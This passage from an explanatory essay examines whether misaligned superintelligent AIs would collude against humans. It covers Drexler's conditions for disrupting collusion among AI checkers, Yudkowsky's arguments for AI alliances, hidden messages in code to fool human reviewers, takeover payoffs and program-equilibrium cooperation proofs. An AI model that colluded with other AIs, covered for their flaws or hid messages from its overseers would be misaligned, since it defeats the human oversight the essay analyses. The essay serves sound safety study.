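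Auditors could also learn the wrong goal from training, as the flight-booking assistant did. An auditor might diligently find flaws while that served its goal, then stop when something else served it better.

### Six conditions for collusion

The engineer Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a group of superintelligent AIs could give trustworthy answers even if none of them were trustworthy individually. Similarly, a customer can get good bread from a selfish baker, because the baker wants to be paid and the customer can go elsewhere.

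One argument concerns oracles, which are AIs that answer questions. Suppose people ask for a program to control a power grid. One AI proposes a program with a hidden flaw that would let the AI cut off the electricity, and other AIs examine the proposal. The deception succeeds only if the examiners keep quiet. A common objection is that superintelligent examiners would all see the advantage of keeping quiet.

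Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. His 2019 report lists five of them, and his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth, communication.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | only a few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| Defectors | the plot can survive some defectors | the plot fails unless everyone joins |
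| Similarity | the AIs have similar histories and goals | the AIs have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | any AI can send information to any other | information moves only through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | the AIs interact repeatedly and see what the others do | each AI makes a single decision and sees little |
| Common knowledge | all the AIs know that these conditions hold, and know that the others know | the AIs lack shared knowledge of their situation |

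The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will report a problem. Suppose each examiner of the power grid program independently has a 5% chance of reporting the flaw. The chance that they all keep quiet is 90% with two examiners and 36% with twenty.

That calculation assumes that one report is enough to stop the program. If people rejected a program only when most of the twenty examiners objected, the chance of stopping this one would be about one in two billion. Larger groups can even help plotters who don't need everyone to join. A coup may need only a few regiments, and a bigger army contains more officers who might join. Dictators sometimes purge their inner circles partly for this reason. So a designer who adds more examiners should also make sure that a single honest examiner can stop a bad program.

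Adding examiners also adds false alarms. If each of the twenty examiners also had a 5% chance of objecting to a good program, at least one would object 64% of the time. Someone would have to investigate those objections, which brings back Karnofsky's problem of the eight-year-old referee.

Examiners that are similar may not act independently. If the twenty examiners are copies that always decide alike, the chance that they all keep quiet is 95%, the same as with one examiner. An examiner with a different history may not notice the opportunity, or may have no use for it. If its goal is to find faults in other AIs' programs, keeping quiet works against that goal.

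Plotters usually have to communicate to agree on what to do, who will do it and when. An examiner that receives only the program and can send only a verdict to a human has few ways to arrange a plot. Designers could also deny the AIs a shared clock, which would make it hard to time a joint move. But a superintelligent AI might be able to hide a message in innocent-looking code, where only another superintelligent AI would find it.

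Repeated dealings help AIs that are plotting together build trust. Two AIs can start with a small favour, see whether the other returns it, and go on to something bigger. An AI that breaks its word can expect the others to punish it later. None of this can happen if each AI makes only one decision and the others never learn what it was. Designers can come close to this by using a fixed model that starts every problem with no memory of the last one. They can also run the same model many times on slightly different versions of a problem, so that the model can't tell which run counts.

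Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two examiners might both be willing to hide the flaw, but each may still report it if neither knows that the other is willing. An AI that knows only about power grids may not know that other examiners exist.

### Would anyone build such a system?

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to create the conditions that disrupt collusion, and people are more likely to adopt a safety measure if they also want it for other reasons. Asking several different AIs produces better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model gives more consistent results than one that keeps changing. An AI with a narrow job often needs only the information relevant to that job.

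In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler extends the idea from answering questions to carrying out large projects. Some AIs compete to propose plans and criticise them. Humans choose a plan, with advice from other AIs that compete to point out its problems. Specialised AIs then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while separate AIs monitor the work and report to humans. Governments and large companies already work roughly like this. They can do things no employee could do alone, without putting any one employee in charge of everything. In another essay, Drexler calls such arrangements "open agencies" and contrasts them with single, opaque agents.

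Drexler is answering the claim that superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude, and one workable design is enough to disprove it. Describing a badly designed group of AIs that would collude does not refute him. But his argument also doesn't show that most groups of AIs would be well designed, or that people would notice if theirs was not.

The most difficult case for Drexler involves AIs that can work out nearly everything from very little information. Even if designers kept such AIs isolated, each might infer that others like it existed and that they would all reason in the same way. They could then act together without communicating. Drexler answers in a footnote that such AIs would also infer that very different AIs existed, some of them acting as judges and competitors, and would see that deception was risky. This answer is reasonable if the judges and competitors differ in ways that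 matter, but if only their assigned roles differ, the AIs might infer that too.

His argument also assumes that people can control what information reaches an AI during its development and use, which was easier to believe in 2019. Today's leading language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, including discussions of how AIs might collude, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of their general situation. Many can also access the internet, and OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents apart failed in July 2026.

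Commercial incentives are also mixed. A customer who wants an AI to run a long project will usually want it to remember its earlier work. One large model may do a job better than a collection of smaller, more varied ones, and running copies of one model is cheaper than training several. A company can give twenty copies different instructions and call them proposers, critics and auditors, but all twenty may rely on the same judgement.

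Even some people who find Drexler's argument convincing admit that it is much weaker for two unconstrained AIs than for a large, carefully designed group. In a proposal called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. This gives the AIs opposed objectives, which is one of the conditions that disrupt collusion, but most of the others may be missing. To collude, each AI needs the agreement of only one other, which may well be a copy of itself. Each can read everything the other says, and over many debates they can learn what to expect from each other. If both would do better in the long run by misleading the judge, the reward for winning one debate may not be enough to stop them, particularly once they are far more capable than the judge.

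Two superintelligent AIs that belonged to rival governments would be even harder to keep apart, because nobody could limit what they knew, remembered or said to each other.

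## Why might misaligned AIs side with one another against humans?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a list of his reasons for expecting it to. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligent AIs, each with a different goal, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is for the AIs to cooperate with one another and not with humans.

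Point 35 is about getting AIs to check each other's work. Suppose people ask one AI to design a machine built from individual molecules, and a second AI to look for hidden dangers in the design. They don't know that the designer's only goal is to fill the universe with staples, or that the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. Even if the designer doesn't know the checker's goal, it can promise half of the universe to any AI that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can confirm that the promise is binding, approving the design gets it half a universe of paperclips, rather than whatever reward humans give honest checkers.

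Yudkowsky adds a version of the argument for readers who doubt that one AI could confirm another's promise. The designer AI could hide code in its design for a third superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The superhuman checker would see this in the code, but a human would miss it.

The AIs in this argument don't need to like each other or want similar things. Its steps are roughly these:

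1. Several superintelligent AIs exist, and none of them cares what happens to humans.
2. Each AI would get more of what it wants by joining the others, taking power from humans and sharing the proceeds than by leaving humans in charge.
3. The AIs can find a suitable deal and trust one another to keep it.
4. Humans can't join the deal, because they can't tell which promises an AI will keep, and the AIs can't predict humans well enough to rely on theirs.
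5. Together, the AIs are strong enough to win.

Whether AIs could trust one another's promises depends partly on technical matters, such as whether they could read each other's code or merge their goals. The other steps depend mostly on what each AI stands to gain and what humans can offer it.

### What Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed about

Later in 2022, Drexler published an essay version of his argument that designers can disrupt collusion, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. If twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, he wrote, it takes some hubris to think you can get them to betray one another. They wouldn't need a brilliant strategy, since each AI could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

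Drexler didn't think this was an argument against his proposal. In 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had observed that worries about collusion led people to dismiss otherwise promising ways of controlling AI, and had asked what assumptions lay behind those worries. Drexler asked the same question. He said that ruling out a whole family of safety measures requires something like a theorem, and that general remarks about "smart entities" fall far short of that.

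Yudkowsky answered that nobody was going to produce a formal proof. He agreed that there are possible sets of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, but said that getting any benefit for humans out of the betrayal would be a separate problem. He also conceded that current training methods might well produce relatively weak AIs that fail to cooperate, but he asked what anyone could do with them that would stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later.

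From then on, they argued less about whether AIs would collude than about what non-colluding AIs could achieve. Drexler thought that the systems Yudkowsky called weak could still be extremely good at engineering, planning, and testing defences by attacking them. Yudkowsky had asked for something powerful enough to flip the table, but Drexler proposed "bolting it to the floor" by using these systems to build strong physical defences before a hostile AI existed. The defenders would move first and could gather as many resources as they liked.

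Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thought only about one narrow piece of molecular engineering, with an alarm that would go off if it began thinking about minds. AIs that spy on each other have to think about minds and deception all the time, and he would rather no AI practised that. He expected his own plan to fail too, but somewhat less often. Another participant worried that a carefully designed group of AIs might take so much longer to build than one general system that less careful developers would finish first.

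Drexler also objected to talking about "superintelligences". He treats superintelligence as a level of performance on a task, which a system can reach without having goals. A language model trained only to predict text can imitate an ambitious person without being ambitious. If an AI has no goals of its own, no other AI can offer it anything it wants, and the argument fails at step 2. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, because developers have since trained language models heavily to pursue goals through long tasks.

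Anyone who wants to rely on a particular group of AIs needs evidence that its members won't collude. Yudkowsky's concession makes such evidence hard to get, because if today's models betray one another in tests, he can say that he expected this of weak AIs and that stronger ones will behave differently.

### Would an AI rather lose to a rival or to humans?

Two other participants in the same discussion argued about whether rival AIs are playing a constant-sum game. If so, the AIs would have no reason to attack humans together.

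One participant said that two AIs with different plans for rebuilding the galaxy are in total conflict, because in the end only one can carry out its plan. The other replied with a hypothetical gamble in which the two AIs remove humans from power and then flip a coin for control of the universe. Whether both AIs would accept depends on how each values the outcome where it loses to the other.

| Who ends up in control | Value to an AI that does not mind who beats it | Value to an AI that hates its rival's goal |
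|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival | 0 | −1 |
| Humans | 0 | 0 |
| The winner of a coin flip between the AIs | 0.5 | 0 |

The theorem AI and the music AI belong in the middle column. The theorem AI wants the computers, and it loses them whether the music AI or humanity ends up in control. The coin flip is worth 0.5 to it and human control is worth 0, so it prefers the coin flip, as does the music AI.

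In an example of the right-hand column, one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible. Humans make a moderate number, so each AI would find human control much better than its rival's control. The coin flip gives each AI an even chance of 1 or −1. This averages 0, the same as human control, so neither has a reason to take part.

Most cases would fall in between. Suppose an AI values its own control at 1, human control at 0 and its rival's control at *r*. If it thinks its chance of beating the rival is *p*, the gamble of joining that rival against humans is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. When *r* is 0, any chance of winning is better than human control. When *r* is −0.5, the AI needs more than a one in three chance, and when *r* is −3, it needs more than three in four. Two evenly matched AIs would both accept the gamble unless one of them thought its rival's victory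 was at least as bad as its own victory was good. AIs whose training had failed in unrelated ways would seldom consider each other's victory that bad.

Developers might try to make two AIs hate each other by giving them exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky accepted that two such AIs might betray each other, but he thought that making them would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives. Someone replied that developers could simply put a minus sign in front of the number of paperclips. That would reverse the reward formula, but an AI can learn a goal that differs from its reward, as the flight-booking assistant did, and this argument is about AIs whose training went wrong. Two AIs trained on opposite rewards could both end up wanting computing power.

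Another assumption in the table is that an AI gets nothing under human control. Suppose instead that it could lawfully earn enough to make human control worth 0.3 to it, and that a failed takeover would leave it with 0. A joint takeover followed by a coin flip would then be worth trying only if the takeover had more than a 60% chance of success. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs economic rights for this kind of reason. A common objection is that machines will eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, so an AI will gain less from trading with humans. The 0.3 would then fall, and a takeover would be worth trying at a lower chance of success.

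The participant who believed in total conflict had a better reply, which counted humans as a third player. Exactly one of the three ends up in control, and each cares only about whether it wins. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, but any two players can still gain at the expense of the third. The two AIs could combine against humans, but either AI could also combine with humans against the other. He argued that, from an AI's point of view, humans are just one more party with the wrong goals.

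His opponent thought the totals would vary, because everyone might die, a war might use up resources, or an AI might care less about the second half of the universe than about the first. An AI that gets 90% of its satisfaction from half of the universe would much rather share the universe than flip a coin for all of it. The reply was that a war over Earth would use up almost nothing compared with a galaxy's resources.

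The three-player version is useful even if the totals vary, because it shows that step 2 of the argument proves less than it seems to. Some other factor has to make the alliance between AIs more likely.

### The power to switch AIs off

One candidate is the AIs' shared instrumental goals, particularly computing power and freedom from being switched off.

Misaligned AIs that compete for computing power could still share an interest in escaping human control. Computing power can be divided, so a larger share for one AI leaves less for the others. Freedom from human control largely can't be divided. If humans lost the ability to shut AIs down, every AI would be safer from them, including any that had done nothing to help. This also gives each AI a reason to let another take the risk, so they might all want humans to lose that ability while each waits for another to act first.

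Waiting is also risky for the AIs, because it gives humans more time to decide to shut them all down. An AI that expects a shutdown soon may prefer an even chance of beating its rival to a growing chance of losing to humans.

On the other hand, the power to shut AIs down also makes humans worth having as allies. Humans who can switch off the music AI have something to offer the theorem AI. If humans had no such power, the AIs would have no reason to fear them or seek an alliance with them. So giving humans more power doesn't determine which side an AI will take.

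The effect of humans' power to shut AIs down seems to depend on how selectively they can use it. If humans can shut down one AI and reliably spare another, they can reward the one that helps them. If they can only turn off every data centre at once, both AIs face the same threat and neither can escape it by helping.

### Who gets to negotiate

Yudkowsky argues that AIs would choose each other because they could work out how other AIs think. Humans couldn't do this, so they couldn't tell which AIs would keep a bargain. He adds that if humans could do this too, they wouldn't need to play AIs off against each other, because they could strike a deal with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

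This makes deals sound harder than they usually are. Banks lend money to strangers whose thoughts they can't read, because they can check the borrower's record and take the house if the borrower stops paying. Similarly, if an AI reports a flaw in another AI's design, engineers may be able to confirm the flaw by running a test, without knowing the informer's motives. They couldn't do this if the flaw was too subtle for them to test, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

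*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) illustrates how misaligned AIs could leave humans out without any malice. Police question three suspects separately. Two of them know each other well enough to guess each other's alibi, but the third is a stranger to both. The first two tell the same story and the third tells a different one, so he looks like the liar, although the others didn't mean to harm him.

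Ruthenis finds the arguments about predicting minds plausible but thinks they aren't necessary. It is enough that powerful parties can talk to one another faster and more easily than they can talk to weak ones. He explains this with a story, which goes roughly like this:

1. Two industrial nations that hate each other both want to colonise the land of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other, in return for protection.
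2. The offer is a good one, and the nation considers it seriously. But its envoys meet their rivals far more often than they meet the tribe, and two people who share a history can settle in seconds what takes the tribesman ten minutes to explain.
3. At one of these meetings, an envoy hints at the tribe's dislike of the rivals in order to win some unrelated point. The rivals become a little more suspicious. The trap is now less likely to work, so the tribe's offer is worth less.
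4. After a few more hints like this, the rivals know about the plan and make an offer of their own. They know what the other nation wants in trade and in other disputes, so their offer is better than anything the tribe could have thought of.
5. The two nations make a deal, and the tribe pays for it.

The tribe in the story loses because the terms keep changing at meetings it doesn't attend, even though nobody is loyal to the other nation. AIs could negotiate far faster than humans. If two AIs exchanged one proposal a second, they could get through 86,400 in the day it took a human committee to reply.

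Misaligned AIs may also have more to gain from one another than from humans. Ruthenis compares the human offer to promising an AI two more paperclips today for good work, while it is negotiating with other AIs over how to divide the galaxy. Two paperclips won't dissuade an AI from covering for another AI today if doing so might win it an extra star system.

One objection is that AIs may not interact as often as the story assumes. A software service usually receives a short request, answers it and keeps no record of it. An AI run this way might plan five minutes of care for a hospital patient and then, with no memory of having done so, check whether a building is structurally sound. It would have little opportunity to negotiate with anyone. Drexler recommends a similar arrangement, and customers' demand for AIs with memory weakens this objection just as it weakens his proposal.

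Negotiating faster also doesn't improve what the AIs can offer one another. In the earlier example, where the theorem AI and the music AI each control 45% of the world's resources and humans control 10%, the theorem AI gains 30% by joining the humans and only 5% by joining the music AI. The music AI can't safely offer more, because the theorem AI would then control over half of the resources and could conquer it next. Faster negotiation decides the outcome only when the offers are fairly close, or when humans are too slow to make theirs in time.

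In the same example, humans might hesitate to make the offer. After the victory, the theorem AI would control 75% of resources and humans 25%, and nothing in the example would stop the AI from taking the humans' share.

### How colonial rivals treated the people between them

People who expect AIs to combine against humans often compare them to the European colonial powers, which fought one another for centuries but still took over most of Africa and much of Asia. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Scramble for Africa as an example of several technologically superior powers dividing a continent by negotiation. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

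Another version of the analogy imagines a Native American who makes a disastrous mistake by telling his people not to worry about the Europeans. He reasons that the Europeans must have laws that keep the peace among themselves, so the tribe can get the same protection by signing treaties and registering as a nation.

A critic of Ruthenis's story objected that in most colonisation, rival empires fought each other for territory and seldom cooperated, and local peoples chose sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for it. The critic admitted they generally didn't, but said outcomes varied a great deal. In North America, the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot, and the choice of colonial allies probably had something to do with it. English colonists and their native allies destroyed the Pequot as a power in the 1630s. The Cherokee kept much of their land for another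 two centuries, until the United States expelled most of them.

The Iroquois are a clearer case of a weaker party playing rivals off against each other. For much of the first half of the eighteenth century they stayed largely neutral between the British and the French and dealt with both, and each empire had to consider what they might do. Their leverage depended on having two empires to choose between. When France gave up Canada in 1763, the British had much less reason to please them. Humans who helped the theorem AI defeat the music AI would lose their leverage in the same way.

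Siam, now Thailand, did better still. Britain took Burma to its west and France took Indochina to its east, and Siam lost territory to both, but it never became a colony. In 1896 Britain and France agreed, without Siam, not to send troops into its central region, because each preferred a buffer to a shared border. So a deal between stronger powers can protect a weaker one that wasn't part of it, provided each stronger power gains by keeping the other out.

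AIs might have less use for a buffer. Britain and France could leave Siam alone because they had other colonies, while an AI with an unlimited goal would want the land and electricity that humans use. Superintelligent AIs would also differ from humans far more than the British and French differed from the Siamese, whose court understood European diplomacy and hired European advisers. Colonial history is decent evidence that bitter rivals sometimes cooperate against a weaker party, but it provides no basis for estimating how often AIs would.

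### Would laws made by AIs protect humans?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that humans would not be safe even in a world of many AIs that respected one another's property. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to the hope that AIs will need property rights and courts to manage their own disputes, and that these will protect humans too. They also aren't sure that there will be several AIs of similar ability, because one might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, or several might build a joint successor to represent all their goals.

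Two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without deciding that most of Earth belongs to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation among the other AIs as a thief, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. They point out that people did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even, until fairly recently, those of people from other cultures.

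The hen does have some protection, because anyone else who took its eggs would be stealing from the farmer. Humans might likewise be safe from most AIs because they counted as the property of one. This would be poor protection, because how humans lived would depend entirely on what that AI wanted them for.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They would predictably lose power before long, though nobody could say exactly when the humans would take over or what government would follow.

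That prediction is safe because everyone knows how people compare with mice. People would start in a much stronger position against AIs than mice have against people, since they own the data centres and can understand at least some of what current AIs do. Whether they would keep these advantages long enough to matter depends partly on how quickly AIs improve. If progress is gradual, AIs might spend years working under human law, each with property and contracts that depend on it. Laws can also be hard to change even when many people want to, because each person expects everyone else to keep obeying the old ones.

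People who share Yudkowsky's view answer that the AIs would behave well only while they were weak. Suppose that after eight peaceful years one AI invents a weapon that could kill all humans but not the other AIs. It could use the weapon and then go on trading and competing with those AIs as before. If they still wanted a legal system, they could negotiate a new one in advance, to take effect once the humans were dead. This argument assumes that the other AIs would allow the attack. An AI that profited from human customers might object, and so might one that worried about who the weapon would be used on next.

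*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) is a more moderate reply to points 34 and 35, and partly answers a hopeful book by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. The book predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The reply predicts an outcome between this and the one Yudkowsky predicts. It also warns that AIs might check one another quite well and still act towards humans like an unchecked government with little need for its subjects.

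Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they explain why the book's fictional catastrophe involves a single AI, called Sable. They expect one AI to cross some important threshold before the others. They also say that a story about factions would have been harder to write and would have ended the same way, unless at least one of the AIs already cared about people.

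The case for treating AIs as partners and humans as outsiders relies heavily on AIs being able to check each other's honesty. Its proponents suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Without such a method, two superintelligent AIs might have as much trouble trusting each other as humans would have trusting either of them.

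## How could AIs with different goals make agreements they can rely on?

Suppose the theorem AI and the music AI would both like a truce, but neither trusts the other to keep it. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma: each gets 3 for a truce and 1 if both attack, and if only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two superintelligent AIs might have no court to enforce a contract, but because they are software, they might be able to read each other's code, count on a similar AI to make the same choice, or build a single successor to replace them both.

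### Programs that read each other

A computer program can read another program's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this fact to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players hand in this program, the files match and each player gets 3. A player who hands in anything else faces an attack and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, an equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before acting. This arrangement works even if the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

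But the rule is fragile. If someone adds a harmless comment to one copy, or if one player writes the rule in Python and the other in C++, the files don't match and the programs attack each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Each program could instead simulate the other to see what it does, but if both do this, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small probability of keeping the truce without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts about twenty steps on average. The last program in the chain keeps the truce, so all the programs before it do too.

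### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues instead describe a program called FairBot, which keeps the truce if it can prove that the other program will keep the truce with it, and otherwise attacks. If everything FairBot proves is true, no opponent can attack it while it keeps the truce.

When two FairBots meet, both keep the truce. This result is harder to see because each program's choice depends on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to attack. It follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

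Take a formal system that includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, and write □P for "the system has a proof of P". Löb's theorem states:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true," then it can prove P. So if it could prove □P → P for a false statement, it could also prove that false statement. This is surprising because □P → P sounds like something a system should be able to prove about any statement.

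FairBots are a special case because their code makes □P → P true. If they find a proof that they will keep the truce, their code makes them keep it. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a similar story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

Let A mean "the first FairBot keeps the truce" and B mean "the second FairBot keeps the truce". The proof then takes five steps:

1. Each program keeps the truce if it finds a proof that the other will, so □B → A and □A → B.
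2. It follows that (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each part separately, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find the proof it needs. Only step 1 uses the programs' code, so two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different languages. The theorem AI and the music AI could each write their own FairBot.

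FairBot also keeps the truce with a program that never attacks, although attacking it would be safe and would earn 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer a program called PrudentBot, which keeps the truce only if it can also prove that the other program would attack one that always attacks. PrudentBot keeps the truce with FairBot and other PrudentBots, but it attacks a program that never attacks. If AIs reasoned this way, humans would gain nothing by promising to stay peaceful no matter what the AIs did.

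### Surprises when proofs have a length limit

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits each FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Roughly, suppose the system proves that, for every *k*, a statement P(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof of at most *n* characters, where *n* grows fast enough with *k*. Then the system proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore keep the truce. With very small limits, they attack each other because the proof they need is too long for them to write out.

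People find these results hard to predict. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two such programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to attack.

Their paper also describes CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which keeps the truce unless it can prove that the other program will attack. Two CUPODs with large limits on proof length attack each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it keeps the truce by default. A proof that they will attack makes them attack, so by the same theorem such a proof exists. With a limit of only ten characters, CUPOD keeps the truce even with a program that always attacks, because no proof of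 the attack is that short.

The 2022 paper left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for one proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CUPOD, and it turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

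The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, if the limits are large.

| | Always keeps truce | Always attacks | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps truce | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always attacks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No program in the table gets more than 3 against FairBot, and FairBot gets 3 against itself. Two players who both use FairBot therefore have no reason to switch.

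A truce can also work without certainty. In another version, each program looks for a proof that the other will keep the truce with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it keeps the truce with probability *q*. The probability that both keep it is then at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 95%.

### Many possible agreements

AIs that can prove things about each other's code could keep a truce without a court to enforce it. But two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because if one will attack no matter what, the other can't do better than to attack too.

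Tennenholtz proves a more general result, of the kind economists call a folk theorem. If all the other players worked against one player, they could hold it down to some lowest payoff. Any outcome that the players can produce, and that gives each player at least its lowest payoff, results from some program equilibrium. In the proof, all the players submit the same program, which specifies an outcome and plays each player's part in it. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player down to its lowest payoff.

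In the truce game, each AI can always get at least 1 by attacking, so an agreement could be very unequal. Suppose it lets the theorem AI attack half the time while the music AI always keeps the truce. The theorem AI then gets 4 on average and the music AI 1.5. The music AI would still accept if its only alternative was a payoff of 1.

But the music AI might have handed in the mirror image of this program, in which it gets 4. The two programs differ, so each punishes the other and both AIs get 1. An AI that commits first can leave the other to choose between a bad deal and a fight that is even worse, so both have a reason to commit quickly. If both commit before reading the other's program, they may end up fighting. Being able to enforce an agreement doesn't settle which agreement is fair, or when hard bargaining becomes extortion.

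The way programs read each other also affects what they can agree on. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

Duclaux and colleagues used a simulation to test which equilibrium a population of programs might settle into. They used eight simple programs, including the four in the table, and a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Programs met at random, and those that earned more became more common. Mutual attack was still an equilibrium, but every population they tried ended up fully cooperative. When they used ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This suggests cooperation may be easy to reach once programs can read each other perfectly, but a test of eight hand-picked programs gives little evidence of which strategies superintelligent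 AIs would consider.

### Making the same choice without talking

Exact copies might be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. An AI that faces an exact copy of itself might conclude that, because they reason the same way, both will attack or both will keep the truce. Its payoff is 1 if both attack and 3 if both keep the truce, so it keeps the truce. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

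Many decision theorists reject the argument that an AI should stay peaceful toward a copy of itself because the copy will make the same choice. They say that one AI's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that attacking gives an AI a better outcome whatever the other does. Defenders reply that two AIs running the same computation on the same input can't make different choices, so neither can attack while the other stays peaceful.

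*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) extends the idea to AIs that are only partly alike. An AI that considers changing its strategy treats this as evidence that similar AIs will make the same change. If the AIs have nothing in common, the result is an ordinary equilibrium. If they are exact copies, they must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

The truce game shows how similar two AIs need to be for a truce to hold. Suppose both plan to keep the truce, and one considers attacking instead. It thinks the other will make the same change with probability *b*. Attacking gives it 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4*b*. Keeping the truce gives it 3, so it should attack only if *b* is below one half.

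Two instances of a language model are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. An instance booking a flight to Lisbon and one booking a flight to Oslo have different prompts, so they are not exact copies, even though they share all their weights. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that AIs still do nearly as well as possible when their similarity approaches 100%. But if two instances have conflicting instructions, it is hard to know whether each should count the other as 99% similar or 40%.

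AIs might also be able to use a rough measurement of how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives a single number for how similar the two programs are and can base its choice on that, without access to the other's code.

The theorem AI and the music AI are a much harder case. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis summarises an argument that even they could cooperate without talking. On this argument, there are only a few ways to reason well, so superintelligent AIs would all reason in much the same way. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If one saw that a plot against humans was worth joining, it would know that the others saw this too. An AI that planned to join the plot and then betray the others would have to expect them all to plan the same thing, and the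 plot would fail.

This argument assumes that an AI should treat its own choice as settling what the others choose, which critics of superrationality deny. Similar reasoning also doesn't guarantee similar choices, since two excellent negotiators may agree on every fact and still differ about whether to honour a deal that nobody can check. Because the theorem AI and the music AI want different things, there may be no single choice for them both to make. Each would have to guess which division of the world's computers the other had in mind.

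### Merging into one AI

If two AIs can't rely on each other's promises, they might build a new AI to replace them both. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed this on a mailing list. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares the choice to one faced by two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these difficulties but makes it harder to get managers and employees to serve the company's interests instead of their own. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because a new AI designed to want exactly what the two agreed on would have no such conflict of interest.

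A simple way to combine two goals is to take a weighted sum of their utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a number for how good it is. If the theorem AI's utility function is T and the music AI's is M, the successor maximises *w*T + (1 − *w*)M, where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that the two AIs agree on beforehand.

Suppose some of the world's computers are better for proving theorems and others for composing music. The successor can use all the computers for one goal, or use each for the job it does best. If the AIs fight instead, they destroy some computers and each has an even chance of winning the rest.

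| | T | M | Successor's score if *w* = 0.5 | Successor's score if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers prove theorems | 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| All computers compose music | 0 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Each computer does what it does best | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| War, on average | 40 | 40 | – | – |

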